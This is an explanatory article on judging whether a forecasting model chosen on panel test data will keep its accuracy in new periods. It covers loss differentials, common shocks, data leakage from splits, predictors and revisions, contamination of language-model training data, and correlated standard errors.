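# Whether a model selected on panel forecasts will do as well in new periods

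## What a panel forecast comparison measures

A panel is a data set that follows many units over several periods, such as the economic growth of each country by year or the sales of each product by month. A panel forecast predicts the next values for all the units. Governments use such forecasts to decide which districts need help first, and companies use them to plan stock and staff. An analyst can fit a single equation to all the units together, which provides plenty of data for the estimates but ignores the differences between units. Fitting a separate equation to each unit allows for those differences but leaves only a short history for estimating each one. Analysts can also use mixtures of the two or machine-learning methods. No method is best everywhere, and Pick and Timmermann report in *Panel Data Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, that the ranking of methods changes from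 one application to the next.

Analysts usually fit each candidate model on the earlier part of the data, score it on the later part and keep the one with the best score. They then use that model to forecast new periods, but its test score may overstate how accurate those forecasts will be. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what goes into the score.

### Two forecasters, 29 countries

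The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both publish forecasts of economic growth twice a year. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, compared the two organisations' forecasts for 29 OECD countries from 1998 to 2016. The countries are the units and the years are the periods, giving 551 pairs of forecasts.

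The forecast origin is the date on which a forecaster commits to a number, and the horizon is the time from then until the outcome. Akgun and colleagues used the forecasts that the IMF publishes in April and the OECD in June, each for the following year. The forecasts for 2009 were therefore made in the spring and early summer of 2008, before that autumn's banking collapse. The OECD had two more months of news than the IMF, but Akgun and colleagues judge the dates close enough to compare. A fair comparison keeps the horizon fixed, because forecasts improve unevenly as the outcome approaches. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, followed the IMF's growth forecasts from April of the year before the target year to October of the target year, and found that accuracy began to improve only in the autumn of the earlier year.

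A loss function assigns a number to each forecast error, with larger numbers for worse errors. The usual choice is the squared error, which gives one large miss more weight than several small ones that add up to the same total. The loss differential is one forecaster's loss minus the other's for the same unit and period, so a negative number means that the first did better. Suppose the OECD forecasts growth of 2.0 percent, the IMF forecasts 1.6, and the economy grows by 1.8. Both miss by 0.2, so both have a loss of 0.04 and the differential is zero. Over the whole panel, with the OECD as the first forecaster, the average differential was 0.009, which slightly favours the IMF but is far from statistically significant.

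The conclusion can depend on the loss function. In a second comparison, covering 127 countries from 1991 to 2019, Akgun and colleagues tested the IMF's inflation forecasts against a naive rule that carries the latest inflation rate forward. The naive rule was better on absolute error by a small but statistically significant margin. It was also better on squared error, but not significantly. Someone worried about a very large error in any single unit might prefer to score a method by its worst unit. Pick and Timmermann point out that averages of several forecasts often look better on that measure than on the overall mean, since they are seldom the best method but also seldom the worst.

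The IMF and the OECD published their forecasts before the outcomes occurred. An analyst choosing between models rarely has such a record and has to imitate one by setting aside a test period, which is used to score the models but not to fit them. The analyst then applies a selection rule to the scores to choose a model. The simplest and most common rule is to choose the model with the lowest average loss over all units and test periods.

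Some model will have the lowest average error even if all of them are equally good. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, illustrates this with two inflation forecasts, one from a survey with a mean squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with a mean squared error of 1.92. An analyst cannot tell from that gap alone whether the survey is the better forecast or was lucky.

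### New units or new periods

We need to know what a score measures before we can judge whether it was due to luck. A model can be used for two different tasks, and Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, give each its own kind of test.

In cross-sectional prediction, the outcome is recorded for some units and missing for others. For example, a statistical office may measure something only in large districts and want a map of the whole country. The right test hides some units completely and has the model predict them from the rest, with every period included in both the fitting and test sets. In sequential forecasting, the units are all familiar and the future is missing, so the right test hides the latest periods and has the model forecast them for the same units. Splitting individual unit-and-period rows at random between fitting and testing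 is common but suits neither task. The model is then fitted on rows from the same units and periods it is tested on, and this leakage makes its score too good.

*Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (Watson, Reid and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for predictions at new locations. It uses daily ozone and fine-particle readings from monitors across California between May and September 2008, when wildfires covered much of the state in smoke. Health researchers need to know what people breathed in places without a monitor, so the relevant quantity is the expected loss at a new location. The natural way to estimate it is to leave out one monitor's entire series at a time. Leaving out random readings instead mostly measures how well the model fills gaps in the record of a monitor already in the training data, which is an easier task.

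Watson and colleagues conclude that "prediction" is ambiguous for such data until one specifies how the test point arises. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) makes the same argument for dependent data in general, and notes that even in a single time series, forecasting the next value is a different task from filling in a missing one. The standard schemes differ in what they leave out, and *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) lists leave-location-out, leave-time-out and a scheme that leaves out both. Even leave-time-out is not quite a forecasting test, because when the omitted block comes from the middle of the record, the model can still learn from later data.

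A model's accuracy for new units in the same periods is weak evidence of its accuracy for the same units in later periods. A model that has learned from 28 countries that 2009 was a terrible year will make a decent guess at 2009 growth in a 29th country, but this doesn't help it forecast 2017. Forecasters mainly care about later periods, and for that purpose the test periods are a sample, usually a small one, of the periods that might have occurred.

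### What goes into a loss differential

A simple formula separates the lasting part of a comparison from the accidental part. Write d_it for the loss differential of unit i in period t, with the candidate model first and the model it has to beat second. Then

d_it = δ + a_i + b_t + e_it

The first term, δ (delta), is the lasting difference in loss between the two models, averaged over units. If δ is −2, the candidate's loss is lower by 2 in the long run. The unit component a_i is how far unit i departs from that average in every period, perhaps because the candidate forecasts small economies better than large ones. The period component b_t is shared by all units in period t and disappears or changes in the next. The remainder, e_it, is noise specific to one unit in one period.

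The OECD and IMF figures give an idea of the first two terms. The overall average of 0.009 estimates δ. The average was 0.079 among the G7, the seven largest rich economies, and −0.014 among the other 22 countries. Taken literally, these averages mean that the IMF was better on the large economies and the OECD on the smaller ones, with unit components of about +0.07 and −0.02. But Akgun and colleagues could not distinguish either group's average from zero, so these differences may well be noise.

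A global recession can create a period component even though it hurts both forecasters, because under squared error a surprise cancels completely from the loss differential only if the two forecasts are identical. Suppose the economy in the earlier example shrinks by 4 percent instead of growing by 1.8. The forecasts of 2.0 and 1.6 percent now have errors of 6.0 and 5.6 and squared losses of 36 and 31.36, so the differential rises from zero to 4.64. The second forecaster did not foresee the recession, but it did better because its forecast was slightly lower. If this had happened in all 29 countries, that one year would have added 0.24 to the 19-year average differential, about 27 times the difference that Akgun and colleagues measured.

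These figures are invented, but real panels show similar movements. Akgun and colleagues extracted the common factors, or patterns over time that many countries share, from the 29 series of differentials. The three strongest factors all fell in 2009. Qu and colleagues compared IMF forecasts with those from Consensus Economics, a London firm that surveys private forecasters, over up to 30 years and 85 countries. For growth, they mostly found no significant difference, except at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF became relatively more accurate.

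Using a single b_t for every country is a simplification. The model in Akgun and colleagues allows several common factors, each of which can affect countries by different amounts. For the growth forecasts, their criterion selected six factors. On the strongest one, 20 of the 29 countries had a negative loading, so the same event could favour the OECD in one country and the IMF in another. To the extent that such effects offset each other, they move the overall average less than a uniform shock would. The simple formula keeps only their net effect on the average.

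Now average the formula over all units and all test periods. The result, the test score, is

test score = δ + average a_i + average b_t + average e_it

For someone predicting new units in the same periods, the b_t in this sum are part of the quantity to estimate, because the new units experienced the same events. The a_i may differ for the new units. For someone forecasting the same units in new periods, the a_i carry over, and they drop out of the overall score because by convention they average to zero across the panel. The b_t do not carry over. The aim is to estimate δ, the expected difference over future periods, but the score also includes the average of the b_t from the test period. The analyst cannot separate δ from that average using the score alone.

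This treats δ as a fixed number, which is an assumption. Diebold's condition for the standard test of equal accuracy is that the expected loss differential is the same in every period. He concedes that this is never exactly true but argues that it is often close enough, and that analysts can check it by plotting the differentials and looking for trends and breaks. Sometimes there is one, as in the inflation comparison above, where the naive rule's advantage in absolute error came mainly from the years before the financial crisis. If the world changes in a way that alters how two models compare, δ changes too, and even a perfect estimate of its old value will be misleading.

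Diebold also objects to test periods on more basic grounds. He argues that full-sample statistics are more efficient than holding data back for deciding which of several models is closest to the truth, and that a held-out comparison is mainly useful for learning how the models have performed in the past. The formula fits the second point, since δ plus the average b_t describes what happened in the test period. The first point is harder to act on, because many full-sample criteria need a likelihood, a formula for how probable the data are under the model, and Watson and colleagues note that some prediction algorithms do not have one. An analyst comparing a regression with a machine-learning method may have no common measure other than the held-out score.

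### Twenty models that are all the same

Knowing δ helps show how far a score can be from it, but δ is never known in real data, so the following example is invented. It is simpler than any real panel. An analyst has 20 candidate models that might replace a reference model, which forecasts an outcome in 200 regions. The test period is eight quarters.

| Feature of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Units | 200 regions |
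| Test period | 8 quarters |
| Forecasts per model | 1,600 |
| Candidates | 20 models, each compared with the same fixed reference model |
| Unit of loss | Points, where 100 is the reference model's average loss |
| Lasting difference, δ | 0 for all 20 candidates |
| Unit components, a_i | Average to zero over the 200 regions |
| Period component, b_t | Standard deviation of 4 points |
| Unit-by-period noise, e_it | Standard deviation of 20 points |

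On this scale, a score of −3 would look like a 3 percent improvement on the reference. The standard deviation of b_t is 4 points, so the shared part of the differential lies between −4 and +4 in about two-thirds of quarters. The noise in a single region has a standard deviation five times as large.

To begin with, every b_t and every e_it is an independent draw from a normal distribution, with no link between quarters or between candidates. Both assumptions are generous, because hard times tend to last longer than a quarter, and a quarter that goes badly for the reference model would in practice make all 20 candidates look better.

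All 20 candidates are exactly as good as the reference, but the analyst does not know this. The analyst computes each candidate's average loss differential from 1,600 forecasts per model and keeps the candidate with the lowest. How much better than the reference will that candidate look?

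## How the data are split, and how information leaks between the parts

The example of the 20 equal models assumes that none of them had any information from the eight test quarters. A model that did would score too well for a reason other than luck, and a longer test period would not correct the error. Whether a model gets such information depends largely on how the analyst divides the panel into training and test sets.

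### Four ways to divide a panel

Cerqua and colleagues assembled yearly data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019 and compared four choices of held-out data: random county-year rows, whole counties, whole states and the latest years.

| What the analyst holds out | What the test rows still share with the training rows | Task that the test suits |
|---|---|---|
| Random unit-period rows | Most units and all periods | Neither |
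| Whole units | All periods, and units much like the missing ones | Predicting units with no recorded outcome |
| Whole groups of units | All periods | Predicting units with no recorded outcome and no recorded neighbours |
| The latest periods | All units | Forecasting the same units later |

If a random split puts one county's 2005 row in the test set, the training set will probably contain that county's 2004 and 2006 rows and most other counties' 2005 rows. The model can then use data from before and after the missing year to fill it in, which no forecaster can do.

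Holding out whole counties removes their histories from the training set but keeps the other counties' 2005 rows, which is fine if the aim is to fill in missing counties on a map. However, neighbouring counties resemble each other, so a model can learn about a held-out county from its neighbours. When Cerqua and colleagues held out whole counties, the mean squared error for the logarithm of income per head was between 0.052 and 0.058, depending on the model. When they held out whole states, it was between 0.062 and 0.072. Holding out counties is the better guide if the missing counties are scattered among recorded ones, because the model will have their neighbours to learn from. If a whole state is missing, the model will not have those neighbours, and holding out states is the better guide.

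Holding out the latest years leaves every county in both the training and test sets. Cerqua and colleagues call this cross-sectional leakage but consider it harmless for forecasting. A model may have learned that a certain county is always poor, or that its income swings more than most. That knowledge will still apply when the analyst forecasts the county's income for next year, because its history will still be available. Hiding the history would make the test harder than the real task. Period components do not carry over to new years in this way. A retailer forecasting sales for shops that have not opened yet would need to hold out both units and periods, a fifth option that Cerqua and colleagues mention but consider too strict for many purposes.

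A stricter split does not always give a better estimate of how well a model will forecast. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tests a model that ranks lines of software by how likely developers are to remove them. Its concordance, roughly the share of pairs it puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the test set consisted of whole files, about 0.75 when it consisted of whole commits (batches of changes that a developer saves together), and 0.72 when the model had to forecast forward in time. Lines from the same commit tend to be kept or removed together, so a split by file leaks information by putting some of them on each side. Holding out entire projects gave the lowest concordance, but that split measures how well the model transfers to projects it was never fitted on. For forecasts on existing projects, the relevant figure is 0.72, though it is unstable: over five cutoff dates,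 forward concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects happened to be removing code.

### How much leakage changes the score

Rainfall in Bangladesh is a clear case of a common shock leaking through a random split. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used daily records from 35 weather stations between 1948 and 2014 to forecast whether the next day would be wet. One of its models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This model's only inputs were the station and the date. Its score was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen wet day higher than a randomly chosen dry one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

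With a random split, this forest reached an AUC of 0.889. With training data up to 1999 and a test period from 2005 to 2014, it reached 0.835, which was worse than the 0.859 from climatology, a lookup table of how often it rains at each station at that time of year. Under the random split, about 80 percent of the other stations' records for the forecast day were in the training set, and rain usually falls on many stations at once. The forest could learn that a particular day in July 1987 was wet, which doesn't help it predict rain on future days.

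The leak can also change which model scores best. For monthly rainfall totals, the random split gave the forest an average absolute error of 77.3 mm against 83.9 mm for climatology. On future years the forest's error was 87.1 mm and climatology's was 80.3 mm, so an analyst who trusted the random split would have adopted the worse method. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal in data from a single Canadian Coast Guard ship, where changing from a random to a chronological split reversed the ranking of two families of models. In that study, every model scored about as well on the test set as on the training set under the random split. Analysts often take such agreement as reassurance that a model has not overfitted, but comparing the two scores would not have revealed the problem here.

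In the county study, Cerqua and colleagues forecast income per head and whether a county would be in recession, which they define as a year in which its income per head fell. They ran 480 models, including some for filling in missing counties, and varied the split, the predictors, the size of the test set and the algorithm. They count a forecasting model as leaked if it used a random split or if its predictors included figures from the year it had to forecast, such as 2014 unemployment for 2014 income. The clean models used only predictors from earlier years and, in the main comparison, were tested on 2016 to 2019.

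For the recession forecasts, random forests had an average AUC of 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without it. Cerqua and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2009, when the Great Recession cut incomes. The averages were then 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it, so the models without leakage ranked counties worse than random guessing would have. For forecasts of income itself, the mean squared error of XGBoost was over 17 percent lower with leakage than without. XGBoost is an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

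The averages for leaked models mix several cases. Cerqua and colleagues publish every model's score, so the causes can be separated for the random forests. Each figure below is the mean AUC of four forests.

| Random forests forecasting recessions | All years | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.708 | 0.442 |
| Same-year predictors only | 0.735 | 0.477 |
| Random split only | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| Same-year predictors and random split | 0.812 | 0.848 |

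Over all years, shuffling the rows and leaving in same-year predictors each add between 0.02 and 0.03 alone, and about 0.10 together. An analyst who does both, which is easy with standard software, would therefore be misled by about twice the headline gap of 0.05.

The 2009 column needs more caution. Some of the random-split test sets for that year contain 4,710 rows, but there are only 3,058 counties, so they must include other years. Ordinary years are easier to forecast than a recession year, so part of the jump from 0.442 to 0.750 probably comes from an easier test. The effect of same-year predictors under the time split does not have this problem, and it is small, at 0.035. The broader lesson that Cerqua and colleagues draw from 2009 still seems logically right to me. A model fitted on earlier years should not be expected to foresee a sudden break, so a very good score in such a year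 is a reason to look for a leak.

To keep all 480 models comparable, Cerqua and colleagues left the settings that analysts normally tune, such as tree depth, at their defaults. Their gaps therefore measure leakage for a given model and exclude selection optimism, which would add to the gaps if an analyst also searched for the best settings.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured several kinds of leakage on 2,047 data sets and ran a separate experiment on data with dates. On the 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time order added 0.023 to the AUC on average, the same as the effect of the random split alone in the county study. The effect was near zero where the data had no real drift over time. Roth also found that computing the mean and spread for rescaling the predictors from the full data instead of the training set, a mistake textbooks emphasise, changed the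 AUC by no more than 0.005. Those data sets mostly have independent rows, so the figure may not hold for a panel with strong trends.

### Cross-validation when units share shocks

Holding out the latest years wastes data, since the model never trains on them and the analyst gets one short test period. Cross-validation is meant to avoid this. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the other four, so every row is used for testing once.

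A panel can be divided into folds of random rows, whole periods or blocks of adjacent years. Folds of random rows have all the leakage of a random split. Whole periods are better, because testing on 2009 removes that year's rows for every county from the training set, but 2008 and 2010 stay in. Blocks of adjacent years, taken across all units, have this problem only at their edges. *Double Machine Learning meets Panel Data* (2024), which needs such folds to estimate causal effects, adds a version that also drops the blocks next to the test block from training. This shrinks the training set considerably, since with 20 years in five blocks of four, a test block in the middle leaves only eight years for training.

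*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) gives the exact trade-off between training size and test coverage when training data always come before test data. If α is the smallest share of the sample in any training set, and β is the share that the test sets cover together, then α + β cannot exceed 1. If every model must train on at least 80 percent of the periods, the tests can cover at most 20 percent. Five-fold cross-validation has an α of 0.8 and a β of 1, which is possible only because it trains some models on data from after their test periods. For example, the fold that tests on the earliest fifth trains entirely on later data.

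Li also proves a limit on the harm from training on future data, which depends on how close those data are to the test rows, not on how much of them there is. On pure noise, where no model can have any skill, five-fold cross-validation with shuffled rows gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes. With contiguous blocks, which use just as much future data, the correlation was 0.004. Noise can produce the higher correlation when the outcomes overlap. If each outcome is a share's return over the next five days, adjacent rows have four of those days in common.

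Overlap is also why a forecasting test needs a gap as long as the horizon. Suppose an analyst makes one-year-ahead forecasts at the end of 2015. A training row that pairs predictors from mid-2015 with growth over the following year contains an outcome from mid-2016, which nobody knew yet. The latest usable row has predictors from the end of 2014. Cross-validation needs a gap on both sides of the test block, and *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* describes the usual method, which is to drop h periods before and after the block. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a version of the same mistake in neural networks that take a stretch of past values as input. Training and test stretches can overlap if the analyst cuts the series into stretches before splitting it.

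A gap sacrifices little data if the past loses its influence quickly. As Li acknowledges, a gap does not prevent leakage when the world changes, because training data from after a change still contain information about it.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary cross-validation is valid for forecasting with purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Each row carries its own recent history as predictors. If those predictors capture all the dependence on the past, the error in a test row is unrelated to the other rows, so it does not matter whether the training rows come before or after it. The errors are uncorrelated when the model includes at least as many past values as it needs. In the paper's simulations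 and a real-data example, random folds did well compared with tests on the end of the series, which use the data less fully.

Analysts can check part of the condition by testing the residuals for serial correlation. The software documented in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* reports this test with the cross-validation scores. If the test finds serial correlation, the cross-validated errors may be too low and analysts should not use them.

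Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that cross-validation can be biased even when the errors are uncorrelated. Take the simplest autoregressive model, in which this period's value is a multiple of the last one plus an error. If the analyst leaves out period 10, its error still affects the value for period 10, which is the predictor in the training row for period 11. The coefficient estimated without period 10 therefore still depends on that period's error. The resulting bias disappears as the series grows longer, and it is absent when the period left out is the last one. In a short series, the bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one is selected. Lusompa does not estimate how large it is.

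In panels, the errors would also have to be uncorrelated across units, which is a more serious obstacle. A common shock makes them correlated within a period even if each unit's errors are unrelated over time. Testing each unit's residuals separately would not detect this correlation.

An invented example with 200 regions shows how this can affect the choice between models. In each quarter, a shock with a standard deviation of 3 points hits all regions, and each region also has its own noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Model A includes a separate effect for every quarter. With five random folds, the training set includes about 160 regions from each quarter, so A can estimate the shock with a standard error of about 0.4 points and account for it in the other 40. Its mean squared error in cross-validation is about 25.2, nearly all from regional noise. In a new quarter, A has no estimate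 of the shock, so its expected squared error is 25 + 9 = 34.

Model B has no quarter effects but makes slightly better use of past values, which cuts the variance of its regional noise from 25 to 24. Its expected error is 24 + 9 = 33, both in cross-validation and in new quarters. An analyst using random folds would prefer A by almost 8 points, though B is better by 1 in new quarters. With folds made of whole quarters, A could not estimate the shock in the quarter it was tested on, and B would have the lower error on average. A model can also learn a quarter's shock without explicit quarter effects. The random forest in Bangladesh did so from the date, and a predictor with the same value for every region, such as a national interest rate, can identify a quarter just as well.

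Empirical comparisons broadly agree with this reasoning, though less clearly. Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, used 96 artificial data sets and 17 real variables, such as air pollution measured at many sites. They compared each scheme's estimated loss with the actual loss on held-out data. Standard cross-validation tended to underestimate the loss, and using blocks as folds seemed to reduce the problem. Holding out the latest data also gave useful estimates, but they were sensitive to the size of the test set. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* covers 174 real single series. Blocked cross-validation suited series whose behaviour was stable over time, and repeating the holdout over several test periods was the most accurate method for the others. Economic panels are seldom stable, so I would use repeated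 forward tests by default, choosing the model again at each forecast origin.

### Predictors and data from the future

Splitting the data correctly by time does not stop leakage from the predictors themselves. The plainest example is a predictor measured in the same year as the outcome. If a model uses unemployment in 2014 to predict income in 2014, the unemployment figure gives it information about shocks that affected both. The model would also be of little practical use for forecasting, because a policymaker would have to wait for the 2014 figures, and by then the year would be over. Cerqua and colleagues advise using only predictors from at least one period earlier and leaving out simple transformations of the outcome.

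Leakage through revisions is harder to notice. Statistical agencies correct old figures, so the number for 2012 in today's database may differ from the one available in early 2013. If later events influenced the correction, a model fitted on today's figures receives information that no forecaster had at the time. Even if they did not, the model gets cleaner data than it would get in use. The standard remedy is to use vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on each past date. In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) used vintages of the standard economic series to estimate current-quarter economic growth in 19 euro-area countries before the official figures appeared. Cerqua and colleagues used revised income data but argue that this caused no leakage, because the revisions came from better methods and classifications and not from later outcomes.

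Company accounts can be worse. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that in 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A model that predicts corporate failure from the restated figures would look remarkably good at spotting Enron.

Hindsight can also affect which units are included. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company gets less news coverage after it closes, so questions written later tend to leave it out, although a forecaster working beforehand would have had to consider it. Keeping only firms with complete records has the same effect on a panel, because it removes the firms that failed. Cerqua and colleagues also needed complete records, but their units were counties, which don't close as firms do, and they lost only 85 of 3,143,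 some to boundary changes and others to missing data.

### Language models with training data from the test period

Suppose one of the 20 candidates is a large language model trained on text that runs to the end of 2025, and the analyst tests all the candidates on the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025. The language model may have absorbed news reports of the outcomes during training, however carefully the analyst splits the panel. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with yes-or-no questions about world events. They use backtests, in which the model forecasts as if from a past date and the researchers score it on outcomes they already know.

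Paleka and colleagues found several ways for outcomes to leak into forecasting tests. The choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2036 and researchers can already score it, then it must have happened. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one benchmark had answers that could be inferred this way, and at least 10 percent of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. Search engines can also leak outcomes, because restricting results by date does not work reliably. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned one about the workings of the Electoral College, although the two became strongly connected only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

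The training cutoff, the date when a model's training text is supposed to end, is not fully reliable either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a stated cutoff of October 2023. After Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

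Researchers often check for such leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have been in the training text, and divided them into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half. The likely cause is that a model has good background knowledge of the months around its cutoff and progressively less of later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leaked outcomes, however many questions there are.

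Even partial leakage has a large effect on the score. These studies use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model would forecast 60 percent without leakage and the event happens, for a score of 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80 percent, the score falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces its score by a fraction w(2 − w). The reduction is largest in absolute terms on questions where the forecast without leakage was far off, so leakage overstates a model's skill most where that skill is weakest.

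Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by further training two copies of an open-weight model on the same 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of certain questions and the other's had those outcomes removed. On questions with no planted documents, the two copies' Brier scores were within 0.003 of each other. Planting one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

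For commercial models, the researchers looked for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually if no answers leaked into training. They found one when they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has a December 2025 cutoff, with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before the cutoff than just after (95 percent interval 0.057 to 0.124). This probably overstates the gain per question, because the same method gave 0.052 in the planted experiment, where the true average was 0.024. They also compared four leading models, including GPT-5.5, with models from other developers and found no significant jump at any of their cutoffs, but this comparison would have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

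The safest remedy is to use only outcomes that occur after the model's release, since its weights normally do not change after that. Paleka and colleagues also consider a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but note that developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the two rules may be equivalent. Either rule shortens the test period. For a language model released in the spring, a quarterly panel would have two complete test quarters by the end of the year.

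## Correlated units: why thousands of forecasts can count as a few

A clean split prevents leakage, but the test period can still favour one model by chance. In the example of the 20 equal models, each model makes 1,600 forecasts, covering 200 regions over the same eight quarters. That would be enough to average out luck if the loss differentials were independent, but a quarter that suits a model in one region tends to suit it in the others.

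### The variance of the average

With N units and T periods, the test score misses δ by the average of T period components plus the average of N × T noise terms, since the unit components average to zero. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws. With σ_b² for the variance of the period component and σ_e² for the variance of the noise,

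variance of the test score = σ_b²/T + σ_e²/(NT)

Adding units shrinks only the noise term. Every unit in a quarter has the same b_t, so averaging over units leaves b_t unchanged. It can be averaged out only over more quarters, which have other values of b_t.

In the example, σ_b is 4 points and σ_e is 20. The period term is 16/8 = 2 and the noise term is 400/1,600 = 0.25, so the variance is 2.25 and the standard error is 1.5 points. An analyst who treats the rows as independent, each with a variance of 16 + 400 = 416, calculates a standard error of √(416/1,600) = 0.51 points, about a third of the correct figure. The 1,600 forecasts give the same standard error as 416/2.25 ≈ 185 independent ones.

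| Regions | Quarters | Rows | Naive standard error | Correct standard error | Independent rows of equal worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 1.02 | 1.73 | 139 |
| 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 0.51 | 1.50 | 185 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 | 0.16 | 1.42 | 205 |
| 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 555 |
| 200 | 32 | 6,400 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 740 |

Using ten times as many regions lowers the standard error from 1.50 to 1.42, and adding more regions cannot bring it below 4/√8, or about 1.41. Using four times as many quarters halves it, from 1.50 to 0.75. The two panels with 1,600 rows have the same naive standard error, but the one with 50 regions and 32 quarters is equivalent to three times as many independent rows as the other.

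The correlation behind this, between two regions in the same quarter, is only 16/416, or just under 0.04. It would be hard to notice in a plot of one region against another, but it matters because each region shares it with 199 others. If ρ is the correlation, N × T rows are equivalent to NT/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, and here the denominator is 8.65.

The naive standard error is too small, so it can make chance differences look like skill. By that standard error, any score more than 1.0 point from zero is significant at the 5 percent level. But with a true standard error of 1.5, a model exactly as good as the reference scores that far from zero about half the time. Standard errors clustered by period, which a later section covers, correct for this.

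### How often naive tests go wrong

Akgun and colleagues simulated 2,000 panels of each size in which two forecasters were equally accurate and two common factors produced about 70 percent of the variance of each loss differential. At a nominal 5 percent level, a test that assumed independent units wrongly found a difference in 48 percent of the panels with 10 units and 10 periods, and in 80 percent with 100 units. The error rate rises because each extra unit shrinks the standard error calculated under independence but barely changes the true one.

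Longer panels did not reduce the naive test's false rejections. With 100 units, Akgun and colleagues found a false rejection rate of 80 percent at both 10 and 100 periods. Extra periods shrink the naive and true standard errors proportionally, so the naive one stays too small by the same factor. For the design of these simulations, the variance formula gives false rejection rates of 43 percent with 10 units and 80 percent with 100, close to the simulated rates.

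The distortion depends on how widely the dependence extends across units. Akgun and colleagues call dependence between units weak if the variance of the average over units goes to zero as the number of units grows, and strong if it does not. A storm that affects a region and its neighbours creates weak dependence, because a larger panel contains more places the storm missed. A common factor that affects units everywhere creates strong dependence. In simulations with dependence between neighbours only, the naive test falsely rejected 10 to 14 percent of the time at all panel sizes, which is two to three times the nominal rate but far below 80 percent.

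The distinction also determines how quickly a larger panel improves the estimate. Akgun and colleagues prove that the standard error falls with the square root of N × T under weak dependence, but only with the square root of T under strong dependence. The rate under strong dependence matches the variance formula, in which the period term dominates as N grows.

Shocks can also affect some groups of units and not others. Qu and colleagues simulated panels in which each of five groups had its own shocks and no shock affected all the groups. The naive test wrongly rejected in more than 40 percent of cases with 50 units and in more than 70 percent with 100, even with 1,000 periods. In the running example, suppose each of five groups of regions had its own independent 4-point component, instead of all regions sharing a national one. The period term would fall from 2 to 16/(5 × 8) = 0.4, and the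 standard error from 1.5 to 0.81. Adding regions within the same five groups could not lower the standard error much further, but adding groups or quarters could.

### When a shared shock cancels

The variance formula takes the period component as given. A factor model shows where it comes from, and why the same recession can ruin one comparison and leave another untouched. The version in Qu and colleagues writes each forecast error as a loading times a common factor, plus noise. With one factor, the error of model m for unit i in period t is

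λ_m f_t + u_itm

The factor f_t is the shock of the period, such as an unexpected fall in demand. The loading λ_m (lambda) measures how much of the shock ends up in the model's errors. If a one-point shock moves every outcome by one point, the loading is 1 when the model predicts none of the shock and 0.8 when it predicts a fifth of it. The noise u_itm is specific to one unit and has variance σ_m².

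Under squared error, the expected loss of model m in a period with shock f_t is λ_m² f_t² + σ_m². The expected loss differential in that period is therefore

(λ_1² − λ_2²) f_t² + (σ_1² − σ_2²)

The shock drops out of this expression when the two models' squared loadings are equal. Both models may then forecast badly in a recession, but their errors grow equally, so the comparison depends only on the noise. If loadings differ from unit to unit, the shock drops out when the average squared loading is the same for both models. When the averages differ, every unusual period shifts the comparison in the same direction, and this shift is the period component.

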